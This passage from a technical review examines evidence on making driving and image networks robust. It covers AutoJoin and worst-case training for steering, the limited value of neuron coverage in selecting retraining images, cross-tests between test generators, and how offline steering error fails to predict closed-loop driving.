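Training on only some of the alterations is a more direct test. When Shen and colleagues used only changes in brightness, accuracy on unseen alterations rose by just 1.6 points and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.3, so training on one kind of change taught the network very little about the others. Adding changes in blue and blur raised the gain on unseen alterations to 2.8 points, and using all nine basic alterations raised it to 13.8.

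AutoJoin needed less variety. The next table shows its accuracy on unseen SullyChen images when it trained on part of the set.

| Alterations used in training | Unseen | Gain over clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 78.31 | +10.9 |
| Hue, saturation and brightness | 80.60 | +13.2 |
| All colour changes | 80.45 | +13.1 |
| All fifteen | 81.86 | +14.5 |

Training on changes in hue, saturation and brightness alone provided 91% of the full gain, even though the test included compression, frost and two kinds of blur. This is the best evidence in either paper that training on one family of alterations can help with another. The evidence is weaker for combined alterations, on which the same network scored 54.78% instead of 64.67%. This is unsurprising, since the combinations include blur, noise and distortion, none of which the network had trained on.

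### How far to trust the scores

Neither team reports repeated training runs for these comparisons, and the results suggest that differences of a point may be due to chance. When Villarreal and colleagues had the program choose at random between lightening and darkening each colour value, instead of using both equally often, this minor change lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points and raised it on combined alterations by 1.6. Shen and colleagues report results for the same method on SullyChen in two tables, and the gain on single alterations is 23.9 points in one and 22.9 in the other. Most of the gains from worst-case training are not much larger than these differences.

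The two papers also disagree about how well Shen and colleagues' method works, although Yu Shen is an author of both.

| Mean accuracy on SullyChen | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen's method, reported in 2021 | 88.36 | 74.63 | 82.91 |
| Shen's method, reported in 2022 | 84.71 | 53.74 | 78.49 |
| AutoJoin, reported in 2022 | 86.90 | 64.67 | 81.86 |

By the 2021 figures, the worst-case method beats AutoJoin on single, combined and unseen alterations. The method's 2022 scores may be lower because Villarreal and colleagues ran it without the extra input channel. Subtracting that channel's contribution from the 2021 scores gives about 85.2% on single alterations and 78.2% on unseen ones, very close to the 2022 figures. But the same subtraction gives 70.3% on combined alterations, far above the 2022 figure of 53.74%, so the combined test images or the trained networks must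 also have differed. AutoJoin's lead is therefore less secure than its top scores throughout the tables suggest.

Near-identical frames are a problem here too. Shen and colleagues sampled SullyChen at five images a second and split the images at random, putting 20 of every 23 in the training set. Only about 2% of the test images would then have no adjacent frame in the training set. Villarreal and colleagues made their test images the same way and probably used the same split. All the methods benefit from this overlap, so their ranking may not change much, but every network looks better than it would on a new road.

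Waymo's recordings are already divided into training and test sets, which should make them a better benchmark. Villarreal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on them to predict how fast the car was turning, a value they rescaled to resemble a steering angle. On unseen alterations, the network trained on clean images scored 57.74% and the one trained on random alterations scored 60.56%. Shen and colleagues' method scored 63.93%, and AutoJoin scored 64.17%.

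However, another of their experiments casts doubt on all the Waymo scores. They fed the decoder's reconstructed images back into the steering network as extra training data. With most of the weight on this part of the loss, the network scored the same 67.70%, with the same MAE of 18.00, on clean images, combined alterations and unseen alterations. Villarreal and colleagues call this state-of-the-art performance. But a network that uses the image should do at least slightly worse when the image is heavily distorted. Unless someone copied the numbers into the wrong columns, the network most likely gave nearly the same answer whatever the image showed. If so, a network that ignored the road beat every method in the Waymo comparison.

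### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison on steering data. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2023) borrows AutoJoin's design to correct for camera tilt when a car hits a pothole, but leaves out the reconstruction loss and doesn't compare random with worst-case training. Research on end-to-end driving has since moved mostly to planners, which choose a path instead of a steering angle. *DriveSuprim* (2025) trains a planner on rotated views because ordinary recordings contain too much straight driving.

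The best recent evidence comes from traffic signs. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on snow and rain from an image generator, repeating each training run five times. It used the same generator in three ways: taking one random version of the weather for each image, taking the worst of ten random versions, and searching in ten steps for the version that caused the largest error.

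In the heaviest snow, the three networks were about equally accurate, at 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8%. In the heaviest rain, the step-by-step search reached 62.8%, compared with 59.2% for a single random version and 59.5% for the worst of ten. Picking the worst of several random copies, as MaxUp does, made almost no difference to accuracy in either case.

The strength of the weather in training made a larger difference. Training on mild rain instead of heavy rain raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1% with random versions and 70.2% with the search. This 4-point difference was statistically significant, but the one in snow was not. Training on random versions of mild rain worked better than searching for the worst heavy rain, and generating the images took about a tenth of the work.

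## Person detectors retrained with and without neuron coverage

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) compared retraining with and without neuron coverage, using networks that find people in photographs of crowds. Every retrained detector improved, but using coverage to select the images brought no clear benefit. None of the steering experiments made this comparison on the same network, so they can't show whether coverage helps to choose training images.

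### Coverage as an extra condition

The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used network that draws a box around each object it finds. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 photographs from the CrowdHuman dataset, used another 5,000 to generate failures, and tested on 4,370 more. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of people the detector found with the share of its boxes that were right. The original detector scored 43.45% on unaltered test photographs, 28.71% on adversarial versions, and 25.32% on versions corrupted with a standard set of artificial distortions.

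They altered the 5,000 photographs in two ways. Natural alterations combined random changes in brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness with filters, mirroring, tiny shifts, rescaling and cropping. Adversarial alterations came from Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report dense clusters of objects that aren't there. An altered image counted as a failure if

$$\frac{\mathrm{mAP}(x_{mut})}{\mathrm{mAP}(x_{orig})} \le \alpha$$

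where $x_{orig}$ is the photograph and $x_{mut}$ its altered copy. They set α to 0.6 or 0.3. If the detector scores 50% on a photograph and 25% on the altered copy, the ratio is 0.5, which is a failure at the looser limit but not at the stricter one.

For some detectors, a failure also had to have higher coverage than its original photograph. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried plain neuron coverage, two variants of it, and a combination of the two variants. The first variant, boundary coverage, counts neurons whose output goes above or below the range seen in training. The second, strong activation coverage, counts only those whose output goes above it.

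The program made the natural alterations in two stages. It first altered 1,000 photographs in each of three rounds and kept the failures with their originals. It then altered those images again in five more rounds to find further failures. It made the adversarial alterations in three rounds of 500 photographs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added the failures to the original training data and retrained with the same settings as before. For each kind of alteration, this produced eight detectors with a coverage condition and two without.

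### Gains with and without coverage

The table shows the relative improvement in mAP over the original detector, in percent, averaged over the two values of α. Figures before the slash are for detectors retrained on natural alterations, and figures after it are for detectors retrained on adversarial ones.

| Coverage condition | Clean test images | Adversarial test images | Corrupted test images |
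|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 / 27.2 | 63.5 / 67.2 | 39.3 / 36.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 26.4 / 25.6 | 52.9 / 63.1 | 33.0 / 35.6 |
| Strong activation | 26.2 / 26.4 | 61.2 / 63.6 | 37.5 / 36.2 |
| Boundary | 26.3 / 26.9 | 63.3 / 64.6 | 37.9 / 36.3 |
| Boundary and strong activation | 26.3 / 26.5 | 63.5 / 62.7 | 38.4 / 35.6 |

On clean images, a relative gain of 26% raises the mAP from 43.45% to about 55%. On adversarial images, the average gain of 64% for detectors retrained on such images raises it from 28.71% to about 47%.

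Of the table's 24 comparisons between a coverage condition and no condition, coverage was ahead in six, by at most half a point, and level in one. With natural alterations, plain neuron coverage, the kind that guides DeepXplore and DeepTest, came last on both adversarial and corrupted test images.

These differences are uncertain because there was only one detector for each setting. The two detectors retrained on natural alterations without coverage improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial images, although they differed only in α. A gap that wide could hide a modest benefit from coverage. The results for detectors retrained on adversarial alterations vary less, and the two without coverage equalled or beat all eight with coverage on adversarial test images.

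The detectors may also have been retrained on different numbers of images. Adding a coverage condition can only shrink the set of failures, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues do not report how many images each detector received. Plain neuron coverage may have done badly because it left fewer images, not because it chose worse ones.

Their condition is also weaker than DeepTest's, which requires an image to activate a neuron that no earlier image activated. They compared each altered image only with its own original, so if darkening a photograph always activated the same ten extra neurons, a thousand darkened photographs would all pass. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using coverage to filter single images, but weaker evidence against using it to search for a varied set.

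The original detector's coverage may explain why the filter didn't help. Corruption cut its mAP from 43.45% to 25.32%, but coverage at a threshold of 0.5 barely changed, from 56.44% to 56.10%. The most harmful distortions activated slightly fewer neurons than clean photographs, so a rule that favours higher coverage would tend to reject those images.

### How much of the gain came from the failures

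All twenty detectors improved by between 24% and 28% on clean images, regardless of the alteration, the value of α or the coverage condition. The gain is so uniform that it probably has a shared cause, such as extra training. The detectors retrained on natural alterations also received the unaltered versions of the images that caused failures, which added up to 3,000 new photographs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not retrain a detector without the failures, or with altered images chosen at random, so their comparison isolates the effect of coverage better than the effect of training on failures.

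Most of the improvement on corrupted images also reflects this general gain. Before retraining, the detector's mAP on corrupted images was 58% of its mAP on clean ones, and afterwards it was about 63%.

The gains on adversarial images are larger. Detectors retrained on natural alterations improved by 61% on average, almost as much as the 64% for those retrained on adversarial ones. Training on one kind of alteration may help with another, or any retraining may weaken the attacks. Attacks of this kind are fitted to a network's weights, and the adversarial test images appear to be a fixed set made before the retraining. New attacks on the retrained detectors would have been a harder test, as new fog would have been for Machiraju and Balasubramanian's steering networks.

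Pavlitskaya and colleagues also conclude that the looser limit on failures worked better, because it let in more images with milder errors. But averaged over the five coverage conditions, the looser limit did better in three of the six combinations of alteration and test set and worse in the other three. Like the ranges of surprise in the Dave-2 experiment, the severity of the failures made no consistent difference.

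### A hundred image classifiers

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a link between coverage and robustness in a much larger set of networks. They trained 25 classifiers from four families on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then attacked each one with three methods. For each method, they retrained the classifier on the original data plus the images that had fooled it, which produced 75 more networks.

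They calculated eight coverage criteria for each network, including neuron coverage, the two boundary variants and surprise adequacy. They also used two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that would change its classification. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

They compared these measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs where the network with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the share where it isn't. A correlation of −0.2, for example, means that the network with higher coverage is more robust in 40% of pairs and isn't in the other 60%.

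The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score lay between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Strong activation coverage was the only criterion that correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on the colour photographs.

These correlations come from comparing different networks on the same standard test images, so they do not show which test images are worth training on. To address that question more directly, Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial images had raised the coverage of the test set for each retrained network, and how much the network's robustness had changed. The two changes were not positively correlated for any coverage criterion, and were negatively correlated for one. They conclude that retraining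 on test cases that raise coverage "does not necessarily improve the model robustness".

The images that added more coverage did not bring larger gains, but this doesn't mean that retraining failed. All of the images came from attacks that ignore coverage, so the study did not test a coverage-guided generator. At least on colour photographs, networks that kept more of their original behaviour after retraining tended to gain more on the CLEVER score.

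### When a few images cover most neurons

Dong and colleagues suggest that coverage may be too easy to achieve. If ordinary images already activate almost all of a network's neurons, only the few that remain can guide the choice of new images. In one of the three networks inside Rambo, for example, Tian and colleagues' 100 seed images covered 97% of the neurons, and the guided search raised that to 98%.

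How easy it is to reach high coverage depends on the network and the threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of standard test sets. The test photographs for ResNet20, an image classifier, covered 99% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.5 but only 14% at 0.75. TinyTaxiNet has a task much closer to steering, estimating an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of a runway. Its 7,386 test images covered 62% of its neurons at 0.5 and 53% at 0.75. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) report that sets of 100 images covered 78% of Dave-2's neurons at a threshold of 0 and 13% at 0.2.

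The boundary variants are much harder to cover, since the test sets that Usman and colleagues examined reached only 0.6% to 6.5% coverage on them. But these variants did not help the person detectors either, so easy coverage can't be the whole explanation.

A more general problem is that coverage counts each neuron separately. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single image with both a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons. An image of a stop sign on an empty road then adds no coverage, so a generator guided by coverage isn't steered towards producing one, even if the network fails on it. Real neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes the number of covered neurons even harder to interpret.

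### Coverage and the steering angle

The case for neuron coverage on steering networks rests largely on the rank correlations that Tian and colleagues found between coverage and steering angle. They take these as evidence that coverage reflects the variety of a network's inputs and outputs and can therefore guide testing. But only Epoch's correlation, at 0.78, was strong, and the signs differ even within a single system, with correlations from −0.19 to 0.10 across Rambo's three networks.

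Epoch's correlation of 0.78 is also ambiguous. If Tian and colleagues used signed angles, with left turns positive, it would mean much higher coverage on left turns, but they report slightly lower coverage on left turns than on right ones. They may instead have used the size of the angle, which would mean that Epoch activates more neurons on sharper bends.

*From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle* (Toohey, Raunak and Binkley, 2021) also studied how new images made with realistic alterations affected a driving network's neuron coverage and output.

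A link between coverage and output does not show that selecting images by coverage improves training, because a large steering angle is not an error. Suppose a sharp bend activates 60 of a network's 100 neurons and the network steers it perfectly, while a straight road in glare activates 30 and the network is 8° off. Selecting by coverage would favour the bend, even though training on the glare would address the error. Extra bends might still be useful, since most recorded driving is nearly straight, but an engineer could select them by the recorded steering angle without measuring coverage. The correlation also concerns single images, and ten sharp bends may all activate the same 60 neurons, in which case they cover no more together than one does alone.

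Harel-Canada and colleagues looked for a link between coverage and steering error. They altered sets of 100 images to mislead two versions of Dave-2, varying how strongly they also pushed for higher coverage. They counted a prediction as wrong if it fell outside the correct two-degree band. Of the 12 correlations they report between coverage and the share of wrong predictions, eight were negative, two were zero, and two were positive, at 0.02 and 0.30.

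Generating images to increase neuron coverage can also make their labels wrong. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, many of the driving scenes turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. A network retrained on such images gets identical white pictures labeled with different angles, so the best it can do is output the average of those angles.

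### From detecting people to steering

The person-detection result probably carries over in part to steering, because in both tasks neuron coverage counts active neurons whether or not the network's output is wrong. But the size of any benefit could differ, since CrowdHuman consists of separate photographs, while a driving recording has thousands of nearly identical frames. A measure that picks out unusual frames might be more useful for driving, although sampling fewer frames per second would also remove much of the repetition. Some of the alterations would also need new labels. For example, mirroring a road image reverses the steering angle, whereas mirroring a crowd photograph only moves the bounding boxes.

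The type of network may matter too. Dong and colleagues found that some correlations reversed in GoogLeNet, one of the four network families they studied, so a result from YOLOv3 may not hold for a network as small as Dave-2.

Later experiments with other networks add little support for neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. *FuzzInsight* (2026) separates the effect of the coverage criterion from that of the seed images when retraining on generated failures. Robustness improved substantially with every way of choosing seeds. The coverage criterion had little effect alone and helped only when combined with a suitable choice of seeds. Altering the same few seeds repeatedly could lead to overfitting. For a steering network, this would mean that the choice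 of which stretches of road to alter matters more than the choice of coverage criterion.

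## Image classifiers retrained on one test generator and tested on another

A retrained network that does better on new images from the same test generator may have become more robust in general, or it may have overfitted to that generator, learning to handle only its alterations and still failing on images from other generators. Most of the steering experiments above can't rule out overfitting because they tested the network on the kind of image it had trained on, as Kim and colleagues did with Dave-2 and DeepXplore. AutoJoin's tests on unseen alterations are an exception, but its training images did not come from a search for failures. In a few studies of image classifiers, researchers retrained a classifier on failures found by one tool and then tested it on images from another.

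### Why held-out images are not enough

Testing a network on held-out images, which it has not trained on, shows whether it has just memorised its training images. But held-out images from the same tool have the same kinds of alteration as the training images. Suppose tool A darkens images, tool B blurs them, and the original classifier gets 20% of each tool's images right. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

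| Retrained on | New images from A | New images from B |
|---|---|---|
| Images from A | 90% | 25% |
| Images from B | 30% | 85% |

An experimenter who has only tool A sees only the 90%. The classifier would get the same score if it had also learned to cope with blur. Holding out more images from tool A would make the 90% more precise but would give no information about the 25%.

The 85% figure shows that a classifier can learn to recognize tool B's images, so the low score of 25% isn't due to blur that makes them illegible. Without that figure, it would be hard to tell whether the low score came from overfitting or from a difficult test.

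### Failures that training on attacks did not repair

The main cross-tests involve two families of tool. Gradient-based attacks calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's loss (its training error) and change the pixels to raise it. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr)$$

J is the loss on image x with label y, and ε is the size of the change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 moves to 0.51 or 0.49, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time, which usually makes it a stronger attack.

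Coverage-driven tools such as DeepHunter work more like DeepTest. They randomly alter images, for example by rotating them or changing their brightness, and then make further changes to the images that raise neuron coverage.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that retraining on gradient-based attacks did not repair the failures exposed by a coverage-driven tool. They attributed this to the types of change involved. The attacks make only differentiable changes, meaning that the loss varies smoothly with the pixel values, while the tool could also make other kinds.

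*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated this work on four image datasets and added a larger network and higher-resolution images. It compared FGSM and PGD with DeepHunter and two of its variants. The retraining was also closer to how a developer might work, because after each round the program generated new failures for the updated network and retrained it again.

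In the replication, retraining on attacks again did not repair the failures found by coverage-driven tools. The replication then tested Yan and colleagues' explanation by restricting those tools to differentiable alterations, but the failures remained. The benefit of retraining on one generator's inputs therefore does not necessarily carry over to another generator that uses the same broad class of alteration.

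The size of the changes may be part of the reason. Attacks usually stay within a limit meant to keep the changes hard to notice, while a coverage-driven tool may brighten a whole image considerably. Training a classifier to ignore tiny, carefully aimed changes does not expose it to large, simple ones. Some failures may also be impossible to repair, such as those on the completely white driving scenes that Harel-Canada and colleagues got from DeepXplore and DeepTest.

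### Choosing test images by their loss

In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a test generator to supply useful training images. They argue that a test is useful only if retraining on it improves the network, so they replaced neuron coverage with measures based on the classifier's loss.

The simplest measure is the loss itself, but some seed images are much easier to push to a high loss than others. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a second measure, first-order loss (FOL), which indicates how close the search has come to the highest loss in a seed's neighbourhood. If the search may move up to a distance ε from the seed, then

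$$\mathrm{FOL}(x) = \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x J(x, y) \rVert_2$$

The gradient of the loss is large on the way up to a peak and zero at the top. With ε at 0.1, an image where the gradient has length 5 has an FOL of 0.5, so a small further change could still raise the loss. If the search continues until the length is 0.2, the FOL falls to 0.02. But the gradient is also near zero where the loss is low and flat, as it often is for easy images. A small FOL therefore identifies a hard image only if the search has been raising the loss or the classifier gets the image wrong.

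Wang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing images by FOL. One divides the range of scores into equal sections and draws the same number of images from each. The other takes half its images from the top of the range and half from the bottom. They compared these with DeepGini, which picks the images the classifier is least certain about. For each of four pools of generated images, they retrained classifiers on the original data plus 1% to 10% of the pool, then measured accuracy on 20,000 images generated by FGSM and PGD.

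Both FOL methods beat DeepGini in all but one case. Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.7 percentage points, and usually by less than 0.3. Wang and colleagues did not compare their methods with random selection.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* and found that drawing evenly across the FOL range had about the same effect as drawing at random. Their own selection rule improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than random selection did, and by 40% to 45% more than DeepGini did. Random selection must therefore have beaten DeepGini, so RobOT's lead over DeepGini may be due more to DeepGini's weakness than to the value of FOL.

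Their rule, contextual confidence, favours failures that persist under small further changes. They alter a failure slightly in several ways and average the classifier's confidence in the original wrong answer. If that confidence is 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 on three altered copies, the score is 0.57. Choosing training images by this score worked better than choosing them at random, unlike choosing them by range of surprise in the Dave-2 experiment.

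### Attack-trained classifiers on other tools' images

In RobOT's cross-test, Wang and colleagues took classifiers retrained on images from FGSM and PGD and ran them on images from DeepXplore and two later coverage-guided testing tools, DLFuzz and ADAPT. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifiers got right, averaged over the three selection methods. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

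| Dataset | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.1 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 44.6 | 33.6 | 43.3 |
| SVHN | 34.6 | 31.0 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Average | 44.7 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

Wang and colleagues report that these averages are 18.6, 26.4 and 23.1 points below the accuracy on attack images, which must therefore have been about 64%. Testing the classifiers only on attacks would have overestimated their accuracy on images from other tools, especially on CIFAR-10.

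Some of the benefit of training on attacks carried over to these images. If the tools made the images to fool the original classifiers, accuracy on them started at or near zero, and training on attacks repaired between a seventh and four-fifths of the failures, depending on the dataset and the tool. In the replication study, by contrast, training on attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter found. A likely reason is that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT all use gradients to alter images, as the attacks do, while DeepHunter alters them at random.

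Retraining on ADAPT's images also raised robustness to the attacks, by an average of 53%, compared with 48% for DeepXplore's images and 31% for DLFuzz's. But Wang and colleagues do not report how well a classifier retrained on ADAPT's images handles new images from ADAPT, which is the figure corresponding to the 85% in the invented table. Without that figure, the drop from 64% to 40% could mean that the classifiers overfitted to the attacks, or only that ADAPT's images are harder.

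In another experiment, Wang and colleagues compared ADAPT with FOL-Fuzz, a generator guided by FOL. They ran each tool for the same amount of time, retrained classifiers on the images it generated, and measured their robustness to FGSM and PGD attacks. The table shows the gain in robustness after 20 minutes of generation.

| Dataset | FOL-Fuzz | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.0% | 27.2% |
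| SVHN | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.4% | 20.5% |
| Average | 51.1% | 34.2% |

FOL-Fuzz did better on every dataset, even though it produced fewer images than ADAPT (about 13,700 on average, compared with 17,900). Most of its average lead comes from Fashion-MNIST. On the other three datasets, it led by an average of 8.6 points.

The test favoured FOL-Fuzz, though. FOL-Fuzz follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, much as FGSM and PGD do, so its training images probably resemble the test images more closely than ADAPT's do. Scoring both sets of classifiers on images from DeepXplore or DeepHunter would have been fairer. The result shows that FOL-Fuzz's images are better than ADAPT's for training classifiers to resist gradient-based attacks, but this has limited relevance to fog or glare.

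Context-Aware Fuzzing recommends evaluating the retrained model on a separate validation set, but such a set can still favour one generator if a similar generator produced it.

### Retraining on the relations a classifier failed

A test generator can also feed back the kind of alteration that caused a failure, instead of the failed images. Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, tried this in a student project at the Technical University of Munich. Their program repeats three steps:

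1. Test the classifier on a set of metamorphic relations, such as the rule that a slightly rotated cat is still a cat.
2. Collect the relations that it fails.
3. Retrain it on images altered in those ways, then test it again.

They built this into four algorithms for semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. One of them, FixMatch, first runs the classifier on a mildly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the classifier is confident enough, FixMatch uses its prediction as the label and trains the classifier to make the same prediction on a strongly altered copy. Metamorphic retraining replaces the standard strong alterations with the relations that the classifier has just failed.

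The experiment therefore compares ordinary augmentation with augmentation aimed at known weaknesses, a comparison that is rare in this literature. The table shows averages over the four algorithms, with results for the standard alterations before the slash and for the failed relations after it. Accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the classifier's top five guesses. Robustness is the share of metamorphic tests passed. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

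| Data | Accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, few labels | 67.5 / 63.25 | 75.75 / 84.75 |
| CIFAR-100, few labels | 12 / 11 | 72.5 / 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100, many labels | 24.75 / 26.25 | 100 / 100 |

Retraining that targeted the failures raised robustness by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by about 4. On CIFAR-100 it did not change average robustness, whether labels were scarce or plentiful. Mostafa and colleagues conclude that ordinary augmentation may be just as good with enough labelled data. Their headline average gain of 17 points matches none of these comparisons.

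Even the gain on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence. The robustness score comes from the same pool of relations that supplied the retraining images, so this is again testing on the training generator's output. The experiment also used only 0.1% of the dataset, or 60 images. Of these, 12 would have been for testing, so a single image could change the accuracy by 8 points.

A model can easily pass these tests by always giving the same answer, as with the fog relation for steering. Mostafa and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may have happened in their results. With few labels on CIFAR-100, one of the standard algorithms scored 100% for robustness and 6% for accuracy, when five random guesses out of 100 classes would score 5%.

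Mostafa and colleagues also compared retraining on only the relations a classifier had failed with retraining on all the relations. Robustness was 84.75% with the failed relations and 75.75% with all of them. This would be direct evidence that targeting failures helps, but the two sets of classifiers may not have had the same labelled training data. The paper describes a different amount of labelled data for this experiment than for the first, yet all eight scores for the failed relations are identical in both, so the earlier results were probably reused.

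### Cross-tests on driving networks

No published study appears to have retrained a steering network on one test generator's failures and tested it on another's. The closest experiment takes a network trained on artificial distortions and tests it in real bad conditions. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) put a network modelled on Dave-2 in a Volkswagen Passat and drove it along a 450-metre public street with three bends and parked cars.

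They fine-tuned a copy of the network on the original images plus one distorted version of each, choosing at random from about 40 distortions at five strengths. They then drove with each network three times in each condition. The table shows how many runs each network completed.

| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
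| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In bad conditions, the original network completed one of twelve runs and the fine-tuned network completed all twelve, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This result is good evidence that artificial distortions can prepare a steering network for real ones, at least on a familiar street, since Lambertenghi and colleagues trained and tested on the same route.

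Some of the real conditions had close artificial counterparts, though, since the distortions included raindrops, sun glare and splatter. A wet road had no obvious counterpart, but the evidence there is thinner. Four of the six runs on it succeeded, including all three by the fine-tuned network. If the two networks were equally good, all three of its runs would be among the four successes one time in five. The experiment also doesn't show that searching for failures helps, because Lambertenghi and colleagues picked the distortions at random, which is in effect ordinary data augmentation.

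Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a repair that did not carry over. In *LaWanle*, they tested a lane-keeping network that plans a path instead of a steering angle. They made it fail by pushing the car off its line at a junction, then fine-tuned it on examples of how to return. The fine-tuned network recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control network trained for equally long without the new examples. But without a push, it completed no more turns than the control in any of three simulators.

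Examples from the network's own driving worked better. At an earlier stage of training, Gao and colleagues let the network drive in one of the simulators, AlpaSim, and had a teacher program label the resulting situations. Leaving those examples out lowered the share of turns completed by 9 points in AlpaSim and by 14 and 15 points in the two simulators where the network had not trained, so the benefit was not specific to AlpaSim. The most important factor may be whether the training examples resemble the errors a network makes when it drives, and examples made with artificial pushes apparently did not.

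There is also some evidence that different tools find similar failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that safety monitors, programs that predict when a controller is about to crash, usually recognised crashes from other test generators with more than 95% accuracy when trained on crashes from one. But recognising a dangerous situation is easier than steering out of it, and a monitor can recognise one even if the driving network has not improved.

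The classifier results suggest that retraining a steering network will help most with alterations made in a similar way to those in its training data. A network retrained on DeepXplore's images might well make fewer errors on images from another gradient-based tool, but there is less reason to expect this on DeepTest's rain images. Kim and colleagues measured large reductions in error on DeepXplore's images, as did Machiraju and Balasubramanian on images with their own fog. These reductions are therefore probably larger than tests on another tool's images would have shown, though the classifier results can't show by how much.

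## Fine-tuning on distorted images, then driving in simulated weather

Most of the retraining experiments described so far measured prediction error on recorded images, which is a poor guide to how well the car drives. In a 2025 simulator study, a Dave-2 network completed more than twice as many runs in bad weather after fine-tuning on distorted images as it had before. But the fine-tuning data also included new roads and a new kind of steering label, so the distorted images may account for only part of the improvement.

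### How small errors add up

In a moving car, each prediction changes what the camera records next, so small errors can build up. Suppose a network holds the front wheels at an angle δ too far to the left on a straight road. The car follows a gentle curve, and after a distance d it is off its line by about

$$e \approx \frac{d^2 \tan\delta}{2L}$$

where L is the distance between the axles. With δ at 0.5° and L at 2.7 metres, the car is 16 cm off after 10 metres, 65 cm off after 20 and 1.45 metres off after 30, which takes less than four seconds at 30 km/h. A good network would respond to the drift and steer back. An offline test can't show whether it would, because the recordings have so few off-centre views.

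Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. They ran three networks from the Udacity competition (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) through 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, varying the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. In the offline test, the car kept to its proper path while the network only predicted steering angles. The network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

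| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and closed-loop tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Together, the three networks passed 194 of the 270 offline tests, but they failed the matching closed-loop test in 150 of those cases (77%), only slightly below the overall closed-loop failure rate of 83%. When a network failed offline, it also failed in closed loop 74 times out of 76. A large prediction error is therefore a reliable sign that the network will fail in closed loop, but a small error is weak evidence that it will pass. In one scenario, the error was below 1° on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

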